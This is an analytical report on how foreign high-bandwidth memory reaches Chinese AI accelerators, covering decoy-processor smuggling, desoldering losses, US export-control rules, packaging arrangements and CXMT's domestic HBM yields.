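At the 2025 price, a smuggler who paid the normal price for memory would have had to recover almost every stack intact to break even, before other expenses. At $4,000, he could break half of them and still make money in most of these cases. This fits The Information's description of the technique as only now catching on. It also suggests that most of the HBM3E on sale in 2025 came by a cheaper route, or that very little was sold.

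If smuggling were meeting most of the demand, competition among the new entrants should push the price down towards their costs. A price that stays at $4,000 would therefore mean that supply from all sources is still well short of demand, though it would not show how much memory is getting through. The figure is also one broker's quote, and he did not specify the stack's capacity or whether it had been inside another package.

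An accelerator usually has six to eight stacks, so 서 puts the memory cost at $24,000 to $32,000 per chip, excluding packaging losses. If 80% of packages work, the memory for each working eight-stack accelerator costs $40,000.

### Does the memory survive removal?

When SemiAnalysis made its allegation in 2025, Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering," according to TechRadar. The Information's sources say workshops in China now recover HBM this way, though many stacks crack or warp. Both accounts may be close to the truth, because they may concern different packages.

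In an ordinary CoWoS-class package, the packaging house solders the memory stack in place, then fills the narrow gap under it with a resin that hardens permanently. It often moulds more resin around the dies. Heat melts the solder but not the resin, so anyone pulling the stack off is likely to tear its connections or crack its silicon. Wang was right that desoldering is not a practical way to get reusable memory from this type of package, though "impossible" may be too strong.

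The Taiwanese packages that SemiAnalysis described were unusual, and their solder was suspected to be weak. SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* reproduces a passage in which SemiAnalysis wrote that it used the word "packaged" in "the loosest way possible". If less held the memory in place, a workshop could remove it with less heat and force. Wang's statement answers that allegation only if Faraday's packages were built in the normal way, which nobody outside the companies has been able to check.

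Even a loosely attached stack can bend or crack if it is heated too quickly or for too long, because its silicon, its metal and the material between its layers expand by different amounts. 한 describes this damage.

The stack's connections are another problem. Besides its 1,024 data connections, an HBM3E stack has others for power and control, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes. The workshop has to leave nearly all the contacts clean, level and undamaged so that a packaging house can join them to a new interposer. If each of 1,024 data connections survives independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all survive is:

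*p*¹⁰²⁴

No more than about one connection in 1,500 can fail if half the stacks are to survive, or about one in 10,000 if 90% are. HBM has some spare data connections, which loosens these limits slightly. Damage also tends to be concentrated in particular stacks, so the true survival rate could be higher than this calculation implies. But the calculation shows why a process that works almost perfectly on each connection can still ruin many stacks.

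Some damage may not be visible. Heat can weaken memory cells so that they lose data sooner, and a small crack may spread only after the stack has been in use. Memory makers have specialised equipment for testing stacks at full speed, but a small workshop probably does not, so the buyer may discover a fault only after packaging, when it can ruin the whole accelerator.

Suppose 5% of the recovered stacks have a hidden fault. The chance that all eight stacks in an accelerator are good is:

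0.95⁸ = 66%

If the packaging process itself succeeds 80% of the time, only 53% of the accelerators would work. At $4,000 a stack, the memory for each working accelerator would cost about $60,000. Buyers should therefore pay much less for a recovered stack than for one that has never been attached, unless the seller can prove that the recovered stack works. The published accounts do not mention two different prices, so it is unclear whether the $4,000 stacks came from decoys.

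Memory can plausibly be recovered from packages made for the purpose, with substantial losses. The only evidence that this happens is the dealers' statements. Nobody has published a failure rate, a test of a recovered stack or a teardown showing one inside a working Ascend chip.

### Is the trade legal?

In *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, Tom's Hardware asks whether the practice is smuggling "if it's technically legal". The idea that it might be legal comes from the US exemption for co-packaged chips, which several news reports describe as judging a package by its processor alone. The actual exemption is narrower and covers only packages whose "dominant function" is processing (BIS, 2024).

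TechRadar argues that it is hard to call processing the dominant function of a package when almost all of its value is in the memory. This argument is persuasive, but value alone can't decide the question. The rule refers to what the package does, and memory is also about half the cost of a normal AI chip.

The ratio of memory bandwidth to computing power is not a reliable test either. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with a slow processor and fast memory. It has about 27 GB/s of bandwidth for every trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 4 GB/s for Huawei's 910C. The H20 is still a processor, because customers use it to run AI models, and the extra bandwidth helps it generate text.

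A smuggler could make the same argument about a decoy, saying that its memory can't do anything without a processor, so any package that computes has processing as its function. This argument would be serious for a slow chip that somebody might use. For example, a processor just below the US performance limits, with six stacks of HBM3E, could generate text reasonably well.

The smuggler reportedly chose to make processors that no data centre would buy. If the workshop throws away every processor without switching it on, the package's only practical function is to hold memory. The case for the exemption is even weaker if the logic die does not work or has no usable connection to the memory stacks. A court or BIS would probably reject the exemption on those facts, although no published decision appears to have settled what "dominant function" means.

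The exporter may also face a presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2025. When a chip factory or packaging house exports a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre or newer technology, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre processor, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. The exporter can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the chip factory packages the die outside China and makes certain attestations.

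This rule covers the type of 16-nanometre die used in the alleged Taiwanese scheme, but BIS wrote it to catch customers who understate a processor's power. A decoy really is weak, so an exporter could describe its performance truthfully and may be able to overcome the presumption. The presumption doesn't apply to a decoy made with older, flat transistors.

Even a package that passes both tests needs a licence if the exporter knows that the memory will go into Huawei's products. US export regulations also prohibit transactions made with intent to evade the controls. A smuggler who designs a useless processor to get memory into China, knowing that Huawei's customers will buy it, would have trouble defending against either charge.

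The legal position changes along the route:

| Step | What matters under US rules | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells HBM to a design firm outside China | Whether the supplier has reason to know that it is going to China | Lawful if the supplier has no such reason |
| The design firm ships packages to Hong Kong | The dominant function, the exporter's intent and any link to Huawei | Probably unlawful on the facts the smugglers describe |
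| Couriers take the packages to the mainland | US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China | The border crossing itself changes little |
| A workshop removes the memory and sells it | A loose stack is controlled again | The sale needs a licence |

Sending loose HBM to Hong Kong requires a US licence, just as sending it to Shenzhen does, so the route through Hong Kong is not in itself a legal loophole. The exemption also no longer covers the memory once it is removed from the processor.

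Carrying the packages in luggage may also break customs law. Travellers generally have to declare commercial goods, and hiding them could be an offence even if the chips themselves were permitted. The secrecy also casts doubt on the claim that these are ordinary processors, because the design firm could send ordinary processors to a mainland customer by air freight.

An inspector might still not notice that an obscure processor in a suitcase carried $24,000 worth of memory. In an earlier case, Hong Kong customs valued smuggled server processors at about $12 million, or roughly $20,000 each, according to the German technology site heise. Heise thought the estimate seemed high for such old Intel chips. Officials who struggle to value a well-known processor would have even more trouble valuing an obscure one.

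The stack count that BIS requires under its separate licence exception for HBM would not expose decoys either, because their memory is diverted after the count. It could catch a packaging house that keeps some memory for itself.

### Could the memory come from Nvidia chips?

China also receives HBM inside finished accelerators that buyers want for their processors. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell several hundred thousand H20s and related chips from its inventory. At six stacks per chip, 300,000 H20s would contain 1.8 million HBM stacks. They also thought that smugglers were bringing in meaningful volumes of the H100 and small numbers of the newer B200. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for chips such as the H200 case by case.

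No published account of the 2026 trade describes anyone removing HBM from these accelerators for use in Huawei's chips, and doing so would usually make little sense. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, which would be worth $24,000 at the Shenzhen price if all six survived removal and $12,000 if half did. The complete accelerator sells for roughly $30,000, and its processor is much better than any that Huawei makes.

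The case is less clear for the H20. Resellers in China offered it for about $12,000 to $15,000 in 2024, and Patel and colleagues describe the H20E, a version with more memory. If the H20E has six stacks of HBM3E and sold for a similar price, its memory could now be worth more than the chip originally cost. But owners would know that too, and the shortage has probably raised the price of the whole accelerator.

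A report about graphics cards comes closest to evidence of harvesting. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, says without naming a source that people in China take apart Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, and reuse its processor and memory in AI accelerators. The card uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory that comes in separate packages on the circuit board. Repair shops can move those packages with common equipment, but the packages can't replace HBM in an Ascend chip.

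Broken accelerators would be the cheapest source of HBM, since a chip with a failed processor has little other value. However, Nvidia's suppliers assemble these chips to last for years in a data centre, with the memory stacks fixed firmly in place. Wang's objection to desoldering would apply fully to these chips.

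## Which Chinese-designed accelerators are packaged outside mainland China, and on what terms?

Some packages that carried foreign HBM to China were real accelerators. Between 2019 and 2023, Baidu used Samsung in South Korea for packaging, Enflame used ASE in Taiwan, and Biren used TSMC, all lawfully at the time. US rules have since stopped most of this trade. Since 19 November 2026, foreign chip factories and packaging companies have generally needed a US licence to ship modern processors designed by Chinese companies to China. Huawei lost access to foreign packaging in 2020 and now appears to package its Ascend chips in China, with some parts scrapped in the process.

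### What the January 2025 rule presumes

A chip factory can't easily tell how fast a customer's processor will be. The customer may refuse to share the design file, and a packaging house may later combine several modest dies into one powerful chip. Until 2025, the US told factories to treat packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits, so the red flag didn't help factories screen orders just below that number.

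The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof for logic dies made with 16/14-nanometre or newer technology, or with non-planar transistors. A chip factory or packaging house that exports one must presume that it is a controlled data-centre processor, whatever the customer says. The exporter could originally rebut the presumption in three ways:

- **Trusted designer.** A designer that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as "authorised", states the chip's performance.
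- **Packaging by the chip factory.** The company that made the die also packages it, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the transistor count is below a limit.
- **Packaging by an approved house.** A packaging house on a BIS list confirms the same thing.

Companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent can't be approved or authorised designers, so Chinese designers have had to use one of the two packaging options, both of which depend on the number of transistors.

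The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package, counting every modern logic die but not the memory. It stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, but rises for packages without HBM to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

The limit was therefore the same with or without HBM in 2025 and 2026. A package with eight HBM stacks and a small processor could meet it as easily as one with no memory.

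### One design that passes and one that fails

The exporter estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. A commonly quoted density for TSMC's 16-nanometre process is about 29 million transistors per square millimetre. If the estimate is too close to the limit, the exporter can count the transistors from the design file instead.

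Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List designs a 16-nanometre processor of 400 square millimetres. It hires ASE in Taiwan to package the die with two stacks of HBM2E:

400 × 29 million = 11.6 billion transistors

ASE is on the approved list and the chip's transistor count is well below 30 billion, so in 2025 ASE could have rebutted the presumption by confirming the count. If the chip runs at 90 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it is also below all the performance limits on data-centre processors, and ASE could have shipped it to China without a licence.

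Now suppose the company puts two dies of 600 square millimetres in one package with HBM:

2 × 600 × 29 million = 34.8 billion transistors

This design fails, so the exporter must treat it as a controlled processor even if it is slow. Without HBM, it would have passed under the 35-billion-transistor limit for 2027.

A 16-nanometre chip with only one logic die cannot exceed the 30-billion-transistor limit, because the largest die that can be made, about 850 square millimetres, holds fewer than 25 billion. Newer technology reaches the limit on a much smaller die. At TSMC's 7-nanometre density of roughly 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches it at 330 square millimetres. CSIS puts Huawei's 910B die at 666 square millimetres, so one such die would have about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

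Passing the transistor test removes the presumption, but the exporter must still classify the chip by its actual performance. Whether the export is legal also depends on the destination and the customer.

### The approved packaging houses

The Bureau of Industry and Security initially approved 24 companies. Its official list, *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, still included Amkor, ASE and Samsung in June 2025. Many of the others mainly test chips or do simpler packaging, so only a few companies on the list can join HBM to a large logic die.

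| Company | Main location for this work | Service |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | CoWoS, usually for dies that TSMC makes itself |
| ASE, including its subsidiary SPIL | Taiwan | Similar interposer packaging, plus some later steps of CoWoS for TSMC |
| Amkor | South Korea | Similar interposer packaging for dies from several factories |
| Samsung | South Korea | I-Cube, which can combine Samsung's own logic dies, memory and packaging |

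A Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC's CoWoS packaging service may still be able to use another company's, although news reports often call all such packaging "CoWoS". ASE and Amkor can package dies from different factories, so the designer has to arrange for both the logic dies and the memory to reach them. Samsung can supply the logic dies, memory and packaging itself, so the designer doesn't need a distributor or a separate packaging house.

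BIS excludes any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent from its list of approved packaging houses because such a company could be pressured to give false information. In February 2025, trade press reported that TSMC was telling Chinese customers it would hold back 16-nanometre and newer products unless an approved house packaged them. Some of those customers had been using mainland packaging houses. The rule therefore at first pushed packaging work for lawful chips out of China and towards companies such as ASE and Amkor.

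The wording could also allow packaging inside China. A chip factory that packages its own dies must do so outside China, but approved packaging companies face no such condition. Amkor has a large plant in Shanghai, and its confirmation for a chip packaged there would have satisfied the rule's literal wording.

### What changed in November 2026

Chinese designers had the packaging options for less than two years. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, but it also leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November and says the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

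The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that neither packaging option is now available if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points. Only the trusted-designer option remains.

Chinese companies can't use that option, so the 400-square-millimetre design that passed in 2025 now needs an export licence, even though the chip is no faster. ASE could still count its transistors accurately, but its count no longer affects whether a licence is required. On the text of the rule, a Chinese company's 16-nanometre networking or car chip with no HBM also needs a licence.

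One account says the change targets Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that keep each chip below the transistor limit and order it from a Korean or Taiwanese factory. The change should make this much harder, but it does less to stop front companies in Taiwan or South Korea. Designers there can still qualify as authorised if they have no Chinese parent and give the chip factory information to pass on to BIS.

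That information includes answers to a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the designer has no website, orders more than a company its size should need, or pays more than the market price. Several of these questions would apply to the Korean design firm that smugglers described to The Information, which reportedly orders HBM for processors nobody wants. But the questionnaire works only if the answers are honest, and a firm run by an experienced chip engineer could probably prepare convincing false ones.

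Authorised status will also soon become temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from April to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied for full approval will keep the status, for at most 180 days after applying. A firm that applies on the last day would have until the end of June 2027. BIS will then have to decide which small design firms to approve, and its decisions could affect decoy processors more than the transistor limits have.

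The January 2025 rule defines five new terms but not "designer". If a Taiwanese firm turns a Chinese client's specification into a finished layout, either company could arguably be the designer. Treating the Taiwanese firm as the designer would defeat most of the rule's purpose.

The presumption also applies only to chip factories and packaging houses. A design firm that takes delivery of finished packages in Taiwan and exports them itself must classify them correctly, but it doesn't have to presume they are controlled. This matters for the alleged 2025 trade through Faraday, because SemiAnalysis says Faraday shipped the packages to China itself.

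### From Baidu to MetaX

Chinese designers have disclosed less about who packaged their chips than about how fast the chips are, and they rarely disclose volumes. Company announcements and listing documents are still enough to identify the main arrangements up to 2023.

| Designer and chip | Introduced | Who packaged it | Memory | US position when introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first Kunlun | 2019 | Samsung | HBM2 | No limit on the chip |
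| Enflame, first DTU | 2019 | Not clear; GlobalFoundries made the die | HBM2 | No limit on the chip |
| Cambricon, MLU290 | 2021 | Probably ASE or Amkor | HBM2 | No limit on the chip |
| Enflame, second DTU | 2021 | ASE | HBM2E | No limit on the chip |
| Biren, BR100 | 2022 | TSMC, using CoWoS | HBM2E | Lawful until October 2022 |
| MetaX, C500 | 2023 | Not clear | HBM2E | Probably lawful until November 2023 |

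**Baidu.** Samsung and Baidu announced in December 2019 that the Kunlun was ready for production on Samsung's 14-nanometre process with its I-Cube packaging. They gave its memory bandwidth as 512 GB/s, which matches two stacks of HBM2. This is the clearest case of a Chinese accelerator with foreign packaging, because Samsung, which did the packaging, announced it.

The US had no performance limits then, but under today's rules the Kunlun would probably need a licence, even though a single 14-nanometre die would easily pass the transistor test. The chip runs 260 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 260 × 8 = 2,080. A data-centre chip with that score is controlled if its performance density is 3.2 or more, which means a logic die of 650 square millimetres or less.

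Baidu's second Kunlun chip, from 2021, used GDDR6, a graphics memory that doesn't need an interposer. Reuters reported that Baidu was among the companies buying Samsung HBM in 2024, which suggests that it returned to HBM for later products. Neither Baidu nor Samsung appears to have announced where those later chips are packaged.

Enflame, a Shanghai company backed by Tencent, had GlobalFoundries make its first processor in the United States on 12-nanometre technology. The chip had 14.1 billion transistors and HBM2 on an interposer, and could perform 80 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its performance score of 1,280 is below all of today's limits. If Enflame had introduced the same chip in 2025, an approved packaging company could have packaged it with HBM and sent it to China without a licence.

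Enflame sold its first chip as an AI accelerator, although the package combined high-bandwidth memory with a processor that is weak by current standards. An inspector who found a similar package in 2025 could not have concluded from the specifications alone that it was a decoy.

Enflame's second processor held four stacks of HBM2E in a package 57.5 millimetres on each side, which the company described as the limit of ASE's process. Enflame gave the processor's top speed as 320 trillion 8-bit operations a second. US export rules score chips by multiplying trillions of operations a second by bit length, which gives this one 2,560. Since late 2023, those rules have required a licence to send a chip with that score to China unless its logic dies cover more than 1,600 square millimetres, nearly twice the area of the largest possible single die.

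Cambricon stated in the prospectus for its 2020 Shanghai listing that it bought wafers mainly from TSMC, and packaging and testing mainly from ASE, Amkor and the Chinese company JCET. The prospectus doesn't list which company packaged each chip. The MLU290, announced in early 2021, had 32 GB of HBM2 and a 7-nanometre TSMC die, so ASE or Amkor probably packaged it, though TSMC could have. In December 2022 the United States put Cambricon on the Entity List, under the provision that covers foreign-made products, and the previously lawful trade then needed a licence.

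Biren's BR100 is the best-known Chinese accelerator to use TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Biren presented it in August 2022 as two TSMC dies with 77 billion transistors and 64 GB of HBM2E. Two months later, the US introduced its first limits on AI processors. Bloomberg reported that TSMC stopped making advanced chips for Biren without deciding whether its product exceeded those limits. The US did not add Biren to the Entity List until a year later, in October 2023. The BR100's transistor count would also have failed the 2025 test by a wide margin.

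**MetaX.** In June 2024, Reuters reported that MetaX and Enflame had given TSMC weaker designs in late 2023 to stay within the new US limits. MetaX's weaker product was the C280. Reuters also said that MetaX's more powerful C500 had sold out in China. The C500 had 64 GB of HBM2E.

Redesigning a chip to stay below a limit is lawful if the specifications are true and the customer isn't under separate restrictions. Because the limits don't cover the memory in a finished chip, a designer could reduce arithmetic speed and keep the full memory bandwidth. The Reuters account concerns dies from TSMC, but it doesn't establish who packaged them or how many chips either company received.

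MetaX says its next chip, the C600, is made with a domestic supply chain, including packaging. It also lists 144 GB of HBM3E for the chip, a memory that Chinese manufacturers were not producing in volume. By packaging in China, MetaX does not have to send finished accelerators across a border, but it needs loose HBM stacks there, and these are the hardest form of HBM to import legally.

Moore Threads built its S80 and S4000 cards around GDDR6, so they contain no HBM, even if a foreign company packaged their processors. The US added Moore Threads to its Entity List alongside Biren in October 2023. Sophgo ordered the TSMC dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators, but another company reportedly packaged those dies in China.

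None of these arrangements shows that Chinese designers were still getting HBM accelerators from foreign packaging houses in 2025 or 2026. Biren, Cambricon and Moore Threads needed a licence to do so. Baidu, Enflame and MetaX had more freedom if they kept their chips' performance low, but have published little about whether they used it.

### Chinese-owned plants abroad

In December 2023, Reuters reported that Chinese designers were asking Malaysian companies to assemble graphics processors in case the US widened its sanctions. Its sources said that some contracts were already in place. They also said the requests covered only assembly, not die manufacture, and that this broke no US rules.

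That description is right about the work, but the finished chip still has to get back to China. If it exceeded the performance limits, a Malaysian packaging house would have needed a licence to send it there, even if the dies had come from China. Assembly in Malaysia was therefore useful mainly for weaker chips or for products the designer would sell outside China. The report was also about graphics processors in general, many of which don't use HBM.

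Reuters reported that Unisem, a Malaysian packaging company controlled by China's Huatian, had seen more interest from Chinese customers. The two other large Chinese packaging companies also own plants abroad. JCET got a plant in South Korea when it bought Singapore's STATS ChipPAC in 2015. Tongfu bought 85% of AMD's packaging plant in Penang, Malaysia, in 2016.

These plants give their owners foreign addresses and experienced staff, but few advantages under US rules:

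| US rule | Effect on a Chinese-owned plant abroad |
|---|---|
| Limit on loose HBM | A seller that knows of the Chinese parent needs a licence to supply it |
| January 2025 list | The plant can't become an approved packaging house |
| November 2026 limits | Powerful chips also need a licence to enter Malaysia or Singapore, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies |

A Korean memory maker can sell HBM stacks to Amkor in South Korea without a licence, but it needs a licence to knowingly supply them to JCET's plant there.

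None of the three companies is known to have packaged HBM with Chinese accelerators at its foreign plants. Unisem and the Penang plant are established in other kinds of packaging and would need time and new equipment to add interposer lines. The plants are more relevant as a possible future channel than as an explanation for the memory already found in Ascend chips.

BIS also planned to extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says that BIS suspended this rule during trade talks with China and postponed it to 10 November 2026. If the rule is in force, Biren or Moore Threads could no longer place a packaging order through an unlisted, majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore.

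### Does Huawei need foreign packaging?

Huawei has more reason than any other Chinese designer to package at home. A foreign packaging house that knows its customer is Huawei needs a US licence whatever the chip's speed, transistor count or memory. The US has also penalised foreign companies for supplying Huawei with much less sensitive products. In June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, Germany's Bosch paid about $36 million over sensors and software that its subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei, because the factories used equipment derived from US technology.

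If Huawei used a front company, it would also have to send its most valuable dies abroad, where customs officers or the packaging house could recognise them, and then bring back large packages that any laboratory could identify.

A CSIS report says that roughly 75% of Huawei's 910Cs "survive" advanced packaging, meaning that they work after assembly. It gives no figure for how many Huawei had already assembled. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), which drew on a Taiwanese news agency, said instead that about 75% "have completed" advanced packaging. This widely repeated error has made Huawei's packaging look further ahead than it was.

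By CSIS's count, Huawei had enough TSMC dies for 1 million 910Cs. If three-quarters of those dies had been packaged by March 2025, Huawei would already have had 750,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected it to make only 653,000 in all of 2025 and estimated that most of its 2024 chips were 910Bs, so their figures are inconsistent with 750,000 910Cs by March.

Foreign packaging could still help Huawei by wasting fewer dies and less memory. If an experienced foreign company got 95% of packages to work, the same dies would make 950,000 accelerators, 200,000 more than at 75%. With eight stacks in each package, 200,000 fewer failures would save 1.6 million stacks of memory. Huawei can get the same benefit without the legal risk by improving its suppliers' processes.

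### How much packaging can China do?

A rough calculation shows how much capacity Huawei needs. Each Ascend die of the 910 generation covers 666 square millimetres, and its four HBM stacks add about 400, so together they take up at least 1,066 square millimetres of interposer. CSIS estimates that 80 of the dies fit on a standard wafer, which uses about 75% of its area. If interposers fit equally well:

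0.75 × 70,700 ÷ 1,066 = about 50 per wafer

The 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues implies 1.46 million dies in finished chips, if all the chips other than the 910Cs are 910Bs. If 75% of dies survive packaging, Huawei's suppliers would have to start with 1.94 million, which would take about 39,000 interposer wafers a year, or 3,200 a month. Industry estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 70,000 wafers a month or more by the end of 2025, so Huawei would need less than 5% of that.

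The most likely supplier is SJ Semiconductor, a company in Jiangyin that SMIC and JCET founded in 2014. In the prospectus for its Shanghai listing, it said it earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from interposer-type packaging in 2024. It also reported that one unnamed customer accounted for roughly three-quarters of its sales. Many observers assume the customer is Huawei, which is reasonable because few other Chinese companies buy so much of this packaging, but the prospectus doesn't confirm it.

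SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since December 2020, which makes it harder for the company to buy foreign equipment. It has kept growing, partly because interposer wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a modern logic die and doesn't need the most advanced tools. JCET and Tongfu have announced similar processes. Both have long experience with complex packages for foreign customers, Tongfu mainly through AMD, but their general packaging capacity is not a measure of how many HBM accelerators they could make.

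Packaging in China therefore constrains Huawei less than memory supply does. A domestic industry of this size can package a few thousand wafers a month. Quality is a bigger concern than volume, because memory is lost when a package fails.

If Huawei takes most of SJ Semiconductor's output, smaller designers such as Enflame and MetaX have to compete for the rest or wait for JCET and Tongfu to expand. They had the strongest reason to keep using ASE, Amkor or Samsung, and the November 2026 rule affects them far more than it affects Huawei. It also removes a lawful way for them to get HBM, because foreign packaging houses now need a BIS licence to send them even a weak accelerator with memory attached. Those that still want Korean memory will need a licence or have to buy loose stacks in China, where Huawei's customers are already bidding for them.

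## Can Chinese-made memory replace the foreign supply?

Chinese-made memory can't yet replace foreign HBM, and it will probably meet only part of the demand in 2027. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, seems to have begun volume production of HBM3E in November 2026, but most of its stacks fail and its samples ran slower than SK Hynix's. Huawei has built one of its 2026 chips around slower memory and says, without naming a manufacturer, that it has designed its own HBM. It has reportedly told customers that its next flagship chip will mostly use Korean memory.

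### Has volume production begun?

The trade press reported that CXMT was making HBM2 in 2024 and sending out HBM3 samples by late 2025, but few figures are available for its output of either. HBM3E has received more coverage. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of risk production, in which a manufacturer makes chips before proving the process reliable.

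On 28 October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT would still begin limited production within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that CXMT had sent chip designers two versions, a standard design and one revised to improve the yield. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the companies testing the memory included Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head.

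In newer estimates published in December, Morgan Stanley put the yield at about 40% and Nomura put it at about 25%, according to 林 (2026) in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Production | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Reuters' sources | Limited production within two months | 20–30% |
| 25 November | Downing | No Chinese maker has HBM in volume | Not given |
| 3 December | Nomura | Not given | About 25% after final testing |
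| 5 December | Morgan Stanley | Volume production since November | About 40% |

Sources disagree about whether volume production has begun, partly because there is no agreed threshold for "volume". *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware) gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. CXMT has delayed completion of its 17.1 billion yuan stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai from mid-2026 to the end of the year. CXMT was probably making HBM3E for customers in November, but not on a large scale.

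The yield figures may also measure different things. HardverFokusz.hu gives yields of about 30% for wafer processing and 70% for the later steps. Together these give 21%, close to its overall figure of 20%. If Morgan Stanley's 40% excludes losses in the later steps, applying the same 70% yield would reduce it to 28%, close to Nomura's estimate.

凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) calls a 40% yield a good start, because Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024. The SK Hynix figure is doubtful, because the company's head of yield told the Financial Times in May 2024 that it was close to its 80% target. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's yield to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027.

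*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the move to China's memory shortage. Producing at low yields makes economic sense at current prices. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks for each good one as it would at 70%. If a good 24 GB stack would cost $360 at a 70% yield, it would cost about $1,000 at 25%, a quarter of the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted for smuggled HBM3E.

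### How many accelerators could CXMT supply?

CXMT has plenty of wafer capacity. Nomura expects it to process 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier, and says the company is aiming for about 600,000 by 2030. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm expects that number to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

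The 2026 figure is only about 9% of CXMT's capacity. The company could move more wafers to HBM, but it would have to give up sales of ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce. Morgan Stanley expects world DRAM supply to fall about 15% short of demand in 2027.

Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. On that basis, the wafers for 2027's accelerators would average about 32,000 a month. If each wafer held 500 of HBM3E's relatively large dies, CXMT could start:

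32,000 × 12 × 500 ÷ 8 = 24 million eight-layer stacks

The table shows how many accelerators those stacks could supply if 80% of packages worked.

| Share of stacks that work | Good stacks | Accelerators with four stacks | Accelerators with eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 million | 1.2 million | 0.6 million |
| 40% | 9.6 million | 1.9 million | 1.0 million |
| 60% | 14.4 million | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

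Morgan Stanley estimates that China will make enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 accelerators. That is near the bottom of this range, so the bank may expect CXMT to add wafers more slowly than SemiAnalysis expects, or it may expect most accelerators to carry eight stacks.

According to 林, 800,000 accelerators would be less than a fifth of the AI chips China ships in 2027, which implies a total of more than 4 million. Some of the other 3.2 million or more will use slower types of memory, so they won't need smuggled HBM. But if even a quarter of them needed HBM, the shortfall would be as large as China's entire domestic supply.

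XMC, a smaller chip manufacturer in Wuhan, adds little to this. Reuters reported in 2024 that it was building a plant for 3,000 HBM wafers a month, a tenth of what SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT in 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. It assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's, so XMC would provide about 12% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM:

0.10 ÷ (0.75 + 0.10) = 12%

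The reported November start of CXMT's volume production casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Those chips would need 1.2 million HBM stacks, including those lost in packaging. CXMT would have had to make most of the stacks during risk production, or within a few weeks of starting volume production, for Huawei to finish the chips by the end of December.

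### Is CXMT's memory good enough?

One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. If that refers to bandwidth, a CXMT stack would deliver less than about 1 TB/s, the midpoint between the two generations. Huawei's 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each stack, so CXMT's memory might be barely fast enough, or Huawei might have to lower the chip's specification. The memory would be too slow for the 960DT, which needs 1.2 TB/s per stack if it has eight stacks.

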